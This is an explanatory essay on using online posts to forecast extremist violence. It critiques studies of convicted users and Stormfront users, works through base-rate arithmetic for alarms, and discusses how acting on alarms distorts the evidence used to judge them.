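The difference for weapons is the most striking, but 0.77% is only about 95 posts, and one or two gun enthusiasts could have written most of them. The statistical tests treated every post as independent, which overstates the strength of evidence from just 20 people.

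Incitement, the category closest to dangerous speech, did not differ significantly. The inciting posts may still have led to violence, since someone who commits none can incite others to it. Researchers would have to track what the posts' readers did to test for that effect.

Brown and colleagues then used posts from all 74 people to train and test a program, always testing it on people whose posts it had not been trained on. This is a strength because the program couldn't succeed by recognising a particular person's style. Given ten posts from a convicted user and ten from a user who was not convicted, the best version gave the convicted user's posts the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 76.7%, but always answering "not convicted" would have been right for 72.7% of the batches.

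Most of this modest success came from the length of posts and their punctuation. The 71% dropped to 58% when the program used only the four topics the researchers had identified (online communication, hate speech, violent action and ideology). Brown and colleagues suggest that long posts with a lot of punctuation are a sign of strong emotion. They may also be a sign of the platform, because people usually write longer messages on a forum like Iron March than in a chat like Discord. That could have helped the program, since convicted users wrote 91% of the Iron March posts in the database but only 10% of those from Discord. Testing the program within each platform would show how much of its success came from this difference.

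Talk of violent action raised the predicted chance that a writer had been convicted, while hate speech and ideology lowered it. The researchers' choice of comparison group could explain part of this, because campaigners against hate are likely to write reports about prominent propagandists, who post a lot of ideology. The hate speech result also conflicts with the hand-coded sample, where convicted users posted more hate speech.

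A University of Bath press release, *Potential terrorists can be identified from social media posts, new research shows* (2024), says the signals were evident up to four years before the crime. However, the program was not trained to estimate when anyone would act, and the paper says that variation in the timing of posts limits what it can conclude about this. A signal that appears four years early may help investigators decide whom to watch, but it is too early to tell them which week to do so.

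### Violent and non-violent users of one forum

For a study by Ryan Scrivens and colleagues, a former violent extremist went through about 7,000 usernames from the Canadian section of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and picked out 49 people known to have been violent and 50 active extremists known not to have been. This method doesn't rely on convictions and keeps everyone on the same platform, but it depends on one person's memory and acquaintances.

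GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022) summarises a comparison of 3,000 posts by violent extremists, non-violent extremists and other users of the same forum. All three groups often posted ideological attacks on outsiders, so such a post is weak evidence of whether its writer is violent. The violent users posted less overall, about 257 times each compared with 353 for the non-violent ones. *Differentiating online posting behaviours of violent and non-violent right-wing extremists* tests whether how much people posted and when they joined the forum predicted which group they belonged to.

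Attempts to recruit people or push them into action are an inconsistent signal of violence. In a further comparison by Scrivens, 500 posts by violent users from the forum's busiest days contained 147 such signs of mobilisation, against 92 for non-violent users. On ordinary days, the counts were 79 for violent users and 140 for non-violent users. A program trained on posts from busy days could therefore flag the wrong people on ordinary days.

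The Stormfront researchers did not record when each person committed violence, so some of the posts may have been written after the violence, perhaps by people who had become more careful about what they wrote. The comparison can help describe violent extremists, but a forecast would have to use only posts from before the first attack.

Both projects started with known cases and looked back, which is an efficient way to study something rare. But about a third of the people in Brown and colleagues' sample had a conviction, a far higher share than among everyone who posts extremist material. In real use, a much larger share of a program's alarms would therefore be false.

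### Seven correct alarms out of 106

The same problem affects forecasts for places. Suppose a country has 20 districts and a monitoring group follows them for 50 weeks, which makes 1,000 district-weeks. Violence occurs in ten of them. The group's alarm sounds before seven of the ten, and also before 10% of the 990 quiet weeks:

| | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 99 | 106 |
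| No alarm | 3 | 891 | 894 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 106 alarms (6.6%) are right, but they are still informative. Violence occurs in 1% of all weeks and about 0.3% of weeks without an alarm, so a district with an alarm is about 20 times as likely to have violence as one without.

The result is also uncertain, because catching seven of ten is compatible with a long-run rate from about 35% to 93%. If an alarm based only on past violence would have caught six of the ten, with the same number of false alarms, then monitoring posts would have added one correct warning in a year. With so few cases, even that could be luck. The group would need data from many more districts or years to know whether reading the posts was worth the effort.

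### A mediator's visit or an arrest

Whether a 6.6% chance of violence justifies acting depends on what the action costs and how much good it does. Suppose the group sends a mediator to talk to local leaders after every alarm, and each visit has a one in five chance of preventing an outbreak that would otherwise happen. The 106 visits would prevent 1.4 outbreaks on average, or one for every 76 visits. If each visit costs $200, preventing an outbreak costs about $15,000, which is well worth spending if outbreaks usually involve deaths or burned houses. Sending mediators to 106 randomly chosen districts would prevent only about 0.2 outbreaks.

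False alarms are tolerable here because an unnecessary visit from a mediator usually does little harm. But if the mediator asks about an attack that nobody was expecting, people may conclude that one is coming. A quiet phone call to someone the group trusts might be a better response to most alarms.

But if the police arrested one person after every alarm, 99 of the 106 arrests would happen in weeks that would have been peaceful anyway. Even in the other seven, the alarm would identify a district and a week but not an attacker, and the person who wrote the angriest post may have had nothing to do with the violence. A stricter alarm that caught three of the ten violent weeks and sounded in only 1% of quiet ones would still be wrong about 10 times out of 13.

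Brown and colleagues likewise recommend using their method only alongside other evidence, to decide which material investigators should look at first. They say using it to identify persons of concern would be inappropriate. The press release is worded less carefully, and quotes Brown as saying that the research "can help to identify people that are genuinely dangerous".

### How acting on an alarm spoils the evidence

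Once people act on alarms, it becomes harder to tell whether the alarms were right. Suppose the mediators prevent four of the seven outbreaks the alarm predicted. The records would then contain six violent weeks, only three of which had an alarm. The alarm would seem to detect half of all outbreaks instead of 70%, and 2.8% of its warnings would seem correct instead of 6.6%. If the mediators prevented all seven, the alarm would look worthless. The same uncertainty affected the Umati project after Kenya's peaceful election in 2013.

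Police action can make an alarm seem more accurate than it is. If the alarm brings 50 extra officers to a district, they may record assaults that would otherwise have gone unreported. The people being monitored may also leave the platform. Williams and colleagues note that many far-right users left Twitter after it became stricter about hate speech. Their departure could reduce the number of hateful tweets, and a forecast that relied on those tweets would then show a falling risk even if nobody had become less hostile.

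The group could avoid much of this by running the system for a year without acting on its alarms, but few people would agree to ignore a warning of a massacre. When there are more alarms than mediators, a more acceptable approach is to send mediators to the most serious cases and draw lots for the rest. The districts that didn't get a visit would show how often violence follows an alarm when nobody intervenes, and comparing them with the districts drawn for a visit would show whether the visits help.

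If half of the 106 alarms in the example were chosen at random for a visit, the unvisited half would have only three or four outbreaks a year. Collecting 50 outbreaks would take about 14 years, or one year in a group of countries with 14 times as many districts. In the meantime, the group should record every alarm before the week begins, and also who responded and what they did, so that nobody has to guess later which quiet weeks were false alarms.
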